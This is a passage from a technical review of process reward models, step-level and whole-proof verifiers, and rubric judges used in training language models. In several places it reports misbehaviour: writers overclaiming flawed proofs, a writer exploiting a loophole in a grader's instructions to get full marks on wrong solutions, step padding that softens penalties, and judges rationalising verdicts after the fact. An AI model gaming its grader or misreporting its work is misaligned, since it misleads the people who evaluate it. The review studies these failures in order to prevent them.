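3. For each step, the system analyses the text under the relevant headings and selects the specific criteria closest in meaning to that analysis.
4. It scores the step on each selected criterion.

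DG-PRM turns several scores into a training signal by ranking one version of a step above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This avoids weighing criteria such as clarity and accuracy against each other, but pairs in which each version is better on a different criterion provide no signal.

Yin and colleagues report that DG-PRM achieves leading results on PRMBench, a test of process reward models, and performs well on unfamiliar kinds of task. But DG-PRM starts from an output that is already divided into steps. It addresses the problem of what to reward, which Liu, Dhole and colleagues could not solve for their puzzles.

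### Agents, whose steps come ready-made

An agent alternates between writing and acting. It might search a database, read the result, think, and search again. Each tool call and its result form a turn, and the software records exactly where each turn begins and ends. If undefined steps were the main obstacle to process rewards, process rewards should work especially well for agents.

The best evidence that they do comes from medicine. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to answer clinical questions by searching medical literature. In each turn, the model reasons and then searches or answers. Working with clinicians, the researchers wrote criteria for five activities and refined them into 15 yes-or-no questions for a language-model judge. The type of turn determines which questions apply. The opening turn must pose a clear clinical question, a search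 must seek relevant evidence, a turn that follows search results must appraise and apply them, and the final answer must include a review of the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues compared this per-turn reward with an outcome reward alone and with a version that spread the process reward over the whole episode. They repeated the experiment on models that had first learned to imitate R1. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

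| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Outcome reward | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| With process reward per episode | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| With process reward per turn | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Rewarding each turn beat the outcome reward in all four settings, by 1.1 to 6.8 points. Spreading the same kind of judgment over the whole episode gained almost nothing and sometimes lowered scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit. For example, a well-chosen first search would lose credit because the agent later misread the evidence. The per-turn version also compared each turn only with turns taken in similar circumstances, but this helped little unless each turn also had its own reward. Dividing the work into steps therefore made the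 process reward useful in this system.

Process rewards also succeeded in data analysis. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, agents reached higher accuracy with process rewards than with outcome rewards. They also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in three attempts, which did not happen with outcome-only training.

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained a customer service agent to help simulated customers by calling tools, and gave it a reward for each turn. Although the turns had clear boundaries, the first, intuitive rewards lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points. These rewards did not match the behaviour that separated successful conversations from failed ones, so training could reinforce the wrong behaviour. The researchers fixed this by measuring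 which behaviour predicted success in sampled conversations and setting the rewards accordingly.

*GRACE-DS* (2026) found a similar gap between reward and success in data science. Prompting agents to maximize their process reward increased that reward only marginally, if at all, and lowered their work's scores on hidden tests.

Some developers measure progress at each turn but define progress separately. *TRACE* (2026) credits each turn with the change in estimated value between one tool call and the next. *SWE-MILE* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, measures progress partly by the share of relevant files the agent has inspected. If a repair involves four files, opening the third raises this share from 0.50 to 0.75, while opening it again adds nothing. The list of relevant files comes from the known solution or from notes made when the dataset was built. Defining progress therefore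 requires knowledge of the task, even though the turn boundaries are already available.

Other developers could reward every turn but don't. *CM2* (2026) checks every turn against detailed yes-or-no criteria but assigns rewards sparingly for stability. The judge in *Orchard* (2026), another system for training coding agents, reads the whole sequence of turns before scoring how carefully the agent tested its work.

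Process rewards can also change an agent's behaviour without making it succeed. In *RLVP* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model fixed almost none of the real software bugs it was given. It learned nothing from outcome rewards, since nearly every attempt received the same failing score. With a process reward, productive actions and test runs increased four- to tenfold and repeated errors nearly vanished. The paper presents these changes as a possible precursor to success, but gives no evidence that the agent fixed more bugs.

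Even when step boundaries are perfectly defined, some failures can't be traced to a particular step. An agent that answers without checking a vital source may fail because of that omission, even if every step it took was reasonable. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trained judges only to predict whether an agent had succeeded. The judges became better at finding the first wrong step, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. The paper attributes the difference to the way agents often fail, through missing actions, insufficient evidence or fruitless exploration, which need not involve any clearly invalid step.

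Process rewards therefore sometimes succeed where steps have natural boundaries, as DeepSeek's objection implies they should, but not reliably. Besides clear boundaries, FaithMed had labeled turns, so its judge could use the type of turn to decide what to look for. A paragraph of free reasoning has no such label. None of these agent studies moved the boundaries while keeping the criteria fixed, so the value of the boundaries alone remains unknown. A single turn can also contain a long reasoning trace before the tool call, with mistakes, corrections and abandoned ideas, and the tool call doesn't divide that trace into steps.

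## Judges that reason before scoring each step

Poorly divided steps would do less harm if the judge could work out what each one contributes to the argument. Most of the process reward models compared so far output a score directly. A generative verifier writes an analysis first, which may help it compensate for poor divisions.

### How a verdict comes about

For each step, a generative verifier:

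1. reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step;
2. writes an analysis of what the step is for and whether its logic and calculations hold;
3. ends with a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect".

Developers who need a numeric score usually take the probability the model assigns to the positive verdict. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, warn that these probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so they reveal little about how doubtful a step is.

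If someone cuts step 2 of the tank solution at the colon, a verifier can write that "16/64 = 1/4" is true but that the previous piece reached that result by striking out digits, and reject the step. It can also match the length of its analysis to the step, writing one line for a unit conversion and a page for a dense paragraph. The analysis can identify the faulty line inside a long step, which a single score can't do.

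An ordinary process reward model receives the same earlier text as a judge that reasons before scoring. Writing an analysis allows more computation on that text, but it adds no information and can't supply the text that comes later. If a step ends just after "16/64 =", there is still no claim to judge.

### Training StepWiser's judge

For StepWiser, Xiong and colleagues built a judge that evaluates the chunks of reasoning their policy marks itself. They prompt the judge to decide whether each new chunk contains any explicit errors, given the problem and the reasoning so far.

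The training labels come from 16 rollouts at each chunk boundary. The absolute and relative rules described earlier look at whether any rollout succeeds, or at the ratio of the success rates after and before the chunk. A third rule gave the best judge. If $Q_k$ is the success rate after chunk $k$, then $B(Q_k) = 1-(1-Q_k)^4$ is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds from there. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a chunk is positive if

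$$Q_k + 0.8\,\big[B(Q_k) - B(Q_{k-1})\big] > 0.$$

If the success rate drops from 0.60 to 0.55, the left side is about 0.54 and the chunk passes. If it drops from 0.50 to 0.125, the left side is about −0.29 and the chunk fails, although the absolute rule would pass it because some rollouts still succeed.

The judge is then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It writes four analyses of each chunk, and each verdict receives a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

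This simple scheme had two problems. With the absolute rule, 70.2% of the smaller model's labels were positive, so a judge could do well by approving nearly everything. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded surplus labels to leave equal numbers of positive and negative ones. Without this balancing, the larger judge's ProcessBench score under the ratio rule fell from 60.5 to 47.9. That judge recognised 95.5% of the sound GSM8K solutions but found the first error in only 42.5% of the flawed ones. The judge's four verdicts also tended to become identical, which left GRPO with nothing to compare, and training stalled after about 200 updates. Loosening the limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability eased this problem.

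With the third labelling rule, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same labels. That difference combines the effects of written reasoning and reinforcement learning. An ablation with ratio labels separates them:

| Judge | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
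| Analysis and verdict, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

At the larger size, reinforcement learning and written analysis each added about 12 points. At the smaller size, written analysis added only 1.9, presumably because a model that reasons poorly gains little from reasoning at length. When the small model learned to write analyses by imitating a fixed set of successful ones, without reinforcement learning, it scored 23.1, slightly below the classifier.

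The judge is prompted to decide whether a chunk contains a mistake, but it is rewarded for matching a label based on how the chunk changed the chance of success. A false cancellation that leaves the success rate unchanged gets a positive label, so a judge that correctly rejects it gets no reward.

The reward also ignores the quality of the analysis. In one published example, a problem gives the weights of Cindy's schoolbooks, and an earlier step assumes that she has two mathematics books and two science books. The new chunk states only that her English book weighs 3 pounds, and the judge correctly approves it. But the judge's analysis lists the two books of each kind among the facts given in the problem, which doesn't specify how many she has. An analysis like this would still earn full reward in training because the verdict is correct.

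The reasoning judge was much better than the classifier at finding errors, but only slightly better at improving the policy's accuracy. Xiong and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy write one chunk at a time and retry each rejected chunk up to five times. Average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 57.4% to 63.2% with the reasoning judge and to 61.5% with the classifier. They also used each to choose training examples for the policy, which then reached 63.0% with the judge's choices and 61.7% with the classifier's. They didn't use the judge's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning of the policy, the use that disappointed DeepSeek.

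### Whether the judge needs step labels

Xiong and colleagues credit part of their success to having a label for every chunk. As evidence, they compare StepWiser with the verifier in *RL Tango* (2025). That verifier also writes an analysis and a verdict for each step, but it is rewarded for judging the final answer correctly and following the required format. It scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, 18 points below StepWiser's best single-sample result.

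The two verifiers differed in too many other ways for the gap to show how much step labels help. The *RL Tango* verifier started from a base model with no instruction tuning, while StepWiser's started from an instruction-tuned one, and they were trained on different problems. StepWiser's judge trained for 800 updates on chunks from a fixed policy. The *RL Tango* verifier trained alongside a changing policy, with a warm-up of 40 updates and then one update for every three policy updates. It also read the whole solution at once and judged all the steps in a single response, whereas StepWiser's judged one chunk at a time.

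*RL Tango* includes the experiment that StepWiser lacks. After GRPO training, the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1% when the verifier's step verdicts supplemented the answer check, compared with 37.0% for the answer check alone. The weight on the step rewards started at only 0.1 and shrank to 0.001 to limit reward hacking.

Those rewards still depend on how the policy divides its work. Each of a solution's $K$ steps receives $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, so ten correct steps give the same total as four. But one wrong step among four gives a total of 0.5, and adding six harmless steps raises it to 0.8, before the algorithm rescales the rewards. Dividing by $K$ removes the direct reward for writing more steps, but padding still reduces the penalty for an error.

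*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in September 2026, made the case for step labels look weaker. Its judge reads the whole solution at once and labels every step, but is rewarded only for predicting whether the solution succeeds. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, compared with 61.9 for StepWiser and 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was given only a prompt.

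The same paper offers a likely explanation for *RL Tango*'s lower score. It applied its method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is from the model family that both StepWiser and *RL Tango* used. The judge quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned to detect wrong solutions without locating the errors. A version that had first learned to imitate R1 improved on both measures. Step labels may therefore matter most for judges that don't yet reason well.

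Getting better at finding errors again improved answer selection only slightly. The judge that gained 25 points on ProcessBench chose among eight candidate answers with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 72.8% before training.

### Learning from written analyses

Two teams instead trained their judges to imitate good analyses. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with solutions to 7,500 MATH problems and labelled each step by the ratio rule, with a threshold of 0.8. QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step and a short program to check it, and the researchers ran the program and gave the model the result. They discarded any solution in which QwQ-32B's verdict on any step disagreed with the rollout label. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

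The filter keeps only solutions for which the value labels and the judge's verdicts agree. A careful judge would reject the false cancellation in the tank solution, but rollouts would pass it, so the filter would discard the whole solution. GenPRM thus avoids contradictory training labels, but its training data includes few errors that still lead to a correct answer.

The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, and 80.5 when it combined eight analyses of each step. A model trained on the same data to give verdicts without analysis or programs scored 60.0. Most of the benefit came from the written analysis. With eight samples, training on analysis alone gave 78.8, while training on programs alone gave 69.6. The labelling rule mattered less, since replacing the ratio rule with the usual hard labels lowered the single-sample score by 2.0 points.

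GenPRM's analyses can also help policies revise their answers. Zhao and colleagues had two policies use them as criticism over three rounds of revision, and average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the policies criticised their own answers instead, it reached only 46.1%.

Khalifa and colleagues needed even less data for their judge, ThinkPRM. They had an early version of QwQ-32B check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 analyses in which every verdict matched the human step labels, using about 8,000 labels in total. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these analyses beat a classifier built on the same model and trained on about 712,000 labels, by up to 8 points on ProcessBench's two olympiad sets. Both were trained only on mathematics, but ThinkPRM was also better at selecting answers to physics questions (by 8%) and programs (by 4.5%).

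The same kinds of reasoning model were unreliable judges before this training. Some solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached their output limit. Changing a few words in the instructions could move the score by 3 to 4 points. Khalifa and colleagues mostly fixed these faults with a few hours of training on one chip.

Their results support step labels more strongly than the September 2026 paper does. When they required analyses only to judge the final answer correctly, they had 128,000 examples instead of 65,000, but the resulting judge was substantially worse. The training method may explain the disagreement. A judge trained by imitation copies any wrong step verdicts in an analysis that reached the right conclusion. Reinforcement learning also rewards such an analysis, but over many samples it can favour the ways of checking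 that most reliably predict outcomes.

### Better judges compared with better cuts

Three of these projects tested the same model with and without written analysis, using the same training data for both.

| Judge | Size | Verdict only | With analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, ratio labels | 1.5B | 34.3 | 36.2 |
| Xiong and colleagues, ratio labels | 7B | 47.9 | 60.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7B | 60.0 | 75.2 |
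| *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* | 4B | 48.2 | 77.7 |

The gains range from 12.6 to 29.5 points for all but the smallest model. StepWiser's judge had gained 3.7 to 5.2 points when self-marked chunks replaced steps split at blank lines, but Xiong and colleagues ran that comparison only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the chunks helped more than the written analysis. Reinforcement learning helped more than either, adding 10.2 points even without the analysis. With ratio labels, the full judge trained on blank-line steps scored 31.0, while a classifier trained on self-marked chunks scored 24.1.

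A better judge can make up for worse steps, but its scores may still depend on how the steps are divided. In StepWiser's experiment, changing the division hardly affected the classifier's average but did affect the reasoning judge's. If written analysis corrected for badly divided steps, the reasoning judge's average should have changed less than the classifier's. The small model may have been too weak to make that correction, and nobody has repeated the test with a stronger one.

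That experiment changed the steps used in training but kept ProcessBench's own well-formed steps in the test solutions, so it also didn't measure how any judge scores a solution that is badly divided into steps. All the scores in the table come from ProcessBench's steps. A direct test would give one trained judge the same solutions with both good and bad step divisions.

### Looking ahead to later steps

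*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing restored context. Its judge receives the problem, the earlier steps and its verdicts on them, the current step and all later steps. It checks whether the current step agrees with what came before, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it is valid in itself and whether it still helps solve the problem.

Hiding the later steps lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 56.3. Hiding the earlier verdicts lowered it to 61.1, and hiding both lowered it to 57.0. Without the later steps, the judge misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% when it could see them. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until the solution builds on them. Part of the drop may instead be due to the judge having been trained with later steps visible.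 On PRMBench, another test of step judgment, hiding the later steps lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

Seeing later steps would also help the judge score a fragment such as "16/64 =", because it could read how the equation ends. But the judge can see later steps only once the solution is complete. To guide a policy as it writes, Zhang and colleagues had to extend each of eight candidate steps into a full solution before judging it. That took 71.7% more tokens than judging the candidates alone, though it raised average accuracy from 48.6% to 55.0%.

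### Problems that a stronger judge leaves in place

All these judges receive their steps from another source. Xiong and colleagues taught the policy to mark its own steps with tags, as did *RL Tango*. Khalifa and colleagues took their steps from PRM800K. Zhao and colleagues found that splitting at line breaks could cut solutions too finely, so they began every response with "Step 1:" and let the policy continue the numbering. These methods take little effort and seem to work in mathematics, but they fix the steps before the judge starts work.

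Labels that come from rollouts also depend on where the steps are cut. Suppose the chance of success falls from 0.50 to 0.33 over a passage. Treated as one step, the passage keeps 66% of its earlier chance and fails a threshold of 80%. If it is split where the chance is 0.41, the halves keep 82% and about 80.5%, and both pass. The changes in value add up to the same total either way, but the yes-or-no labels change with the cut. A judge trained on these labels would learn to approve the two halves and reject the whole, however well it reasons.

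Rollout labels also become much less informative when a reasoning model writes the rollouts. *Athena* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, and more than 98% of steps were labeled correct because the model usually recovered from errors. Balancing the correct and incorrect labels as StepWiser does would leave only about 4% of them. Training on outcomes avoids this problem, but the judge still has to return one verdict for each step it receives.

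Finally, these judges must generate text for every verdict, which makes DeepSeek's complaint about overhead more serious for them than for classifiers, which generate none. StepWiser's judge may use up to 3,096 tokens on a single chunk. GPRM uses about 19,000 tokens per problem, counting input and output, to check a finished solution. At that rate, judging the roughly 5.3 million responses in R1-Zero's training would take about 100 billion tokens, even if those responses had been no longer than the test solutions.

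Judging all of a solution's steps in one response takes less compute than judging each step separately. The instruction-tuned judge in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* generated about 1,800 tokens for an entire solution. But earlier verdicts then affect later ones. Khalifa and colleagues observed that after ThinkPRM labeled one step incorrect, it was more likely to label later steps incorrect too, so one mistaken verdict can lead to others.

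## Judging a whole answer without cutting it

A judge that reads the entire answer doesn't need anyone to divide it into steps. DeepSeek built such a judge in November 2025, ten months after publishing its objection to process reward models. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and rewarded it with scores from another model that reads each proof from beginning to end.

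DeepSeek's earlier case relied on checking final answers by rule, but many proofs have no final answer to check. Shao and colleagues also report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid ones.

### Training the verifier

The judge, which Shao and colleagues call a verifier, receives a problem, a proof and a short set of grading rules. It writes an analysis of the faults it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is generally sound but has small errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap.

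To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a reasoning model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. The experts gave each proof one overall score, so the labels don't mark where a step begins or which step is wrong. The verifier's reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's, provided its response follows the required format.

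The verifier can earn this reward for a correct score even when its analysis is wrong. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. The verifier could miss the gap, report a nonexistent error in a sound calculation, and still earn full reward by answering 0.5. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so reporting a nonexistent fault lowers the reward even when the score is right.

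With this change, the average rated quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings came from the meta-verifier and were also part of the training reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly. But the unchanged accuracy suggests that a verifier can score proofs just as well when its reasons are worse.

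### Rewarding the writer for admitting faults

The verifier's score then became the main reward for the proof writer. When Shao and colleagues asked the writer to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself, and $m$ is the rating of the writer's self-analysis, from 0 to 1. A response in the wrong format gets zero reward. The table shows the highest reward the writer can get, with $m = 1$.

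| Verifier's score | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For a proof that scores 0.5, the total reward is $0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62$ if the writer assesses it accurately, but at most $0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50$ if the writer claims it is perfect. Repairing the proof and assessing it accurately would raise the reward to 1.00. The writer therefore gets the highest reward by fixing the faults it can and reporting the rest.

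The incentive depends on the verifier noticing the fault, though. If the verifier misses it and gives the proof a 1, the formula rewards overclaiming, because a writer that claims perfection can earn 1.00, while one that admits the fault and claims 0.5 earns at most 0.88.

### Labels without annotators

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues alternated between training the verifier and training the writer. They also automated the labelling of new proofs:

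1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault, several times over. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported fault survives checking, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

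In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't give a rate. This is a substantial answer to DeepSeek's second premise, that good labels are hard to get in large numbers. However, if the verifier misses a fault in every analysis, the procedure gives the proof a label of 1, which trains the verifier to keep missing that fault.

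For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 checks. Experts found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports that on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, human graders gave it 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half. Google's Gemini Deep Think, which had won gold at the IMO, scored 65.7% on the advanced half.

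### The proof and the reasoning behind it

The verifier's prompt contains the problem and the written solution, but not the writer's reasoning trace. The writer can use up to 128,000 tokens per attempt, and the finished proof leaves out most of the false starts.

DeepSeekMath-V2 judges finished proofs, so it avoids the long reasoning traces that are hardest to divide into steps. Zou and colleagues had already found that older process reward models judged final responses much better than the traces that led to them. Good results with finished proofs don't show that a judge could assess a long trace equally well without dividing it.

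In mathematics, a judge can ignore the reasoning trace with little loss, because a proof has to stand on its own. A lucky guess does no harm if the writer then proves that it is right. Training still adjusts the trace along with the proof, but the reward depends only on the proof. A written justification for a hiring decision, however, can be sensible and still omit the deciding consideration, and a judge that reads only the justification can't detect the omission.

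### Finding faults and assigning credit

DeepSeekMath-V2 judges reasoning without predefined steps, but its training reward doesn't assign credit to particular parts of a proof.

The grading instructions tell the verifier to discuss the key steps and any steps it doubted, so it decides for itself what counts as a step, after reading the whole proof. It can point to a single symbol, a contradiction between two distant paragraphs, or a missing case, which isn't located in any step. During the search for better proofs, the writer receives the verifier's analyses along with the proof to be revised, and can use them. This is good evidence against the strong reading of DeepSeek's first premise, at least for written mathematics.

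Training, however, reduces the analysis of each proof to a single score. The verifier could identify exactly what is wrong with the false cancellation in the tank solution, but a score of 0 would also penalize the valid first line. The verifier improves what the reward measures, but the reward is still formally a process reward with one step.

As with answer checks, the lack of partial credit matters most when every attempt fails. A proof with nine sound lemmas and one fatal gap gets 0, the same score as nonsense. The reward for self-assessment can then favour only the responses that admit failure. Scores for individual lemmas could distinguish between such attempts. Shao and colleagues don't compare their reward with a step-level one on the same proofs, so it is unclear how much step-level scores would have helped. The competition results also reflect both training and a very large search.

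### What followed in 2026

The closest successor comes from the chip company NVIDIA. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely kept DeepSeek's reward design but removed the self-assessment term, so the writer's reward depended only on its proof. They trained on problems that their starting model solved in one to three of four attempts, which avoids most groups in which every proof fails. Their system used three versions of one model to write proofs and two of those versions to verify proofs during the search. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than gold required. Strong results therefore don't require the self-assessment reward, although they report no comparison with and without it.

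*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also applied DeepSeek's search procedure, a cycle of writing, verifying and refining proofs, to a model with 30 billion parameters. It used 128 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times.

DeepSeek now uses a formal check as the final test where it can. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in ordinary language, filters them by self-verification, and sends the ones that pass to an agent that writes a formal proof in Lean. The system scored a perfect 120 on the 2025 Putnam. Whole-proof judgment guided the search, but a proof counted only if a formal checker accepted it. Such a checker avoids the judge's errors but requires translating the argument into formal language.

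### How far to trust a whole-proof judge

Some judges approve proofs that are plainly wrong. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 assessed 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but it accepted seven, or about 15%. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgments fixed this.

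Majority voting helps little because a judge may miss a subtle fault in most of its readings. Suppose a judge notices a particular fault in 30% of its readings. In eleven independent readings, it has a 98% chance of noticing the fault at least once, but only an 8% chance of noticing it in most of them. Huang, Tang and colleagues therefore reject a proof as soon as any reading finds a fault (*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, 2026). DeepSeek's search applied much the same rule, requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks.

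This strictness also causes more correct proofs to be rejected. If a judge wrongly faults a sound proof in 3% of readings, requiring the proof to pass all eleven readings would reject it 28% of the time. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) measured the trade-off with three inexpensive judges and 435 proofs that experts had graded. When all three judges had to approve a proof, 88.7% of the accepted proofs were correct, compared with 78.6% under majority voting. But the judges accepted only 58.5% of the correct proofs, compared with 81.9% under majority voting.

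Moshkov and colleagues found a steeper trade-off when they tested their verifiers on 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult ones. A panel of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct.

| Approvals required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

They chose the strictest rule because a rejected proof can still be refined, while accepting a wrong one ends the search. Wrongly rejecting a proof does more harm when the rule is used as a training reward, because the model becomes less likely to produce correct proofs that were marked down.

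More readings don't help with a fault that every judge overlooks. One of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 checks relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. All three of the team's models had given the proof full marks eight times out of eight. At the IMO, the team's verifier and the outside jury both estimated about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded. The excess came entirely from two proofs that each earned one point, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share.

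Repeated refinement can lead a writer towards such blind spots. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier system in which, for 28 of 30 advanced problems, the internal grader gave a solution full marks five times in a row. Most of these solutions were completely wrong. The researchers traced the mistaken grades to a loophole in the grader's instructions, which the writer had found by revising its proofs in response to feedback.

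Their remedy brings back a kind of division. When a proof stalls, a model picks out the unproved claims on which the proof depends. Fresh copies of the model, which haven't seen the proof, then try to prove each claim and its opposite. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this system scored 87.6% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench for about $9 a question. Dang and colleagues estimate that DeepSeekMath-V2 could cost up to $3,000 a question, but their system used a newer model, so the improvement can't all be credited to the method.

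Huang and colleagues show that even arbitrary cuts can help. Their best method checks the whole proof, then directs the judge's attention to each half, then to each quarter, and stops when it finds a fault. It divides the proof by length, without trying to find complete steps. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, three rounds raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

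Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher with the method on the 2025 IMO problems. It got 13 of 42 points without verification, 17 when each proof had to pass twelve readings of the whole, and 22 when proofs were checked in progressively smaller parts. Checking in parts also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the twelve full readings. These are single runs on six problems, but they fit the benchmark results. The judge uses the parts to decide where to look, and they don't need their own labels, so a badly placed cut does little damage. Dividing a proof can therefore be useful even without a definition of a step.

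*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with human graders, using solutions to six olympiad problems with subtle errors planted in the solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. With ordinary prompting, the best model reached 0.53 when given only the problem and the solution, as DeepSeek's verifier is. A reference solution and marking scheme helped, but every model stayed below 0.70. These were general-purpose models choosing among eight grades, so a trained verifier with three grades might do better.

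Judges also tend to be generous. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with experts who spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs 0.18 too high on average.

Expert grades contain mistakes too. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected although the benchmark listed them as correct. Nine had critical errors that the human graders had missed, another nine had minor errors, and only two of the objections were baseless. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Counting every disagreement with experts as an error therefore overstates how often strong judges are wrong, at least when they reject a proof.

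### Answers with no standard of proof

Outside mathematics, a common way to judge a whole response is to use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the method, a language model assesses each criterion and the developer combines the results into one reward. This extends training to tasks without a single correct answer but makes it depend heavily on the judge. (The paper's own thesis is that training is robust to erroneous rewards.)

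A rubric splits the judgment into criteria, each of which can apply to the whole answer. For example, a grader can judge whether an essay "addresses the strongest counterargument" without deciding where one step ends. Someone still has to choose which criteria matter and how to weigh them, which may be no easier than defining a step.

DeepSeek has adopted this approach for tasks that are hard to verify. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company no longer trains a separate model to output a single number. The policy judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. DeepSeek says this requires few human annotations. But because the same model writes and judges, it is likely to miss its own mistakes, as happened in the systems that accepted wrong proofs.

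A judge can reach the correct overall verdict and still misjudge individual criteria. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges to compare two responses by writing a rubric, deciding which response was better on each criterion, and then choosing an overall winner. They compared these decisions with evaluations derived from human feedback.

| Training | Correct overall winner | Correct on individual criteria |
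|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75% | 58.62% |
| Reinforcement learning on the overall winner | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| Reinforcement learning with supervised criteria | 76.68% | 65.75% |

Rewarding the judge only for picking the correct overall winner made it better at picking winners but worse at judging the individual criteria that were supposed to justify its choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a judge can pick a winner from superficial cues, such as length or style, and then write criteria to match. To prevent this, they trained a separate model to compare the responses on one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's overall choice, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model. They also used reference rubrics to teach the judge which criteria to consider. When they removed the reward for individual criteria but kept the reference rubrics, the judge's accuracy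 on those criteria fell to 56.45%.

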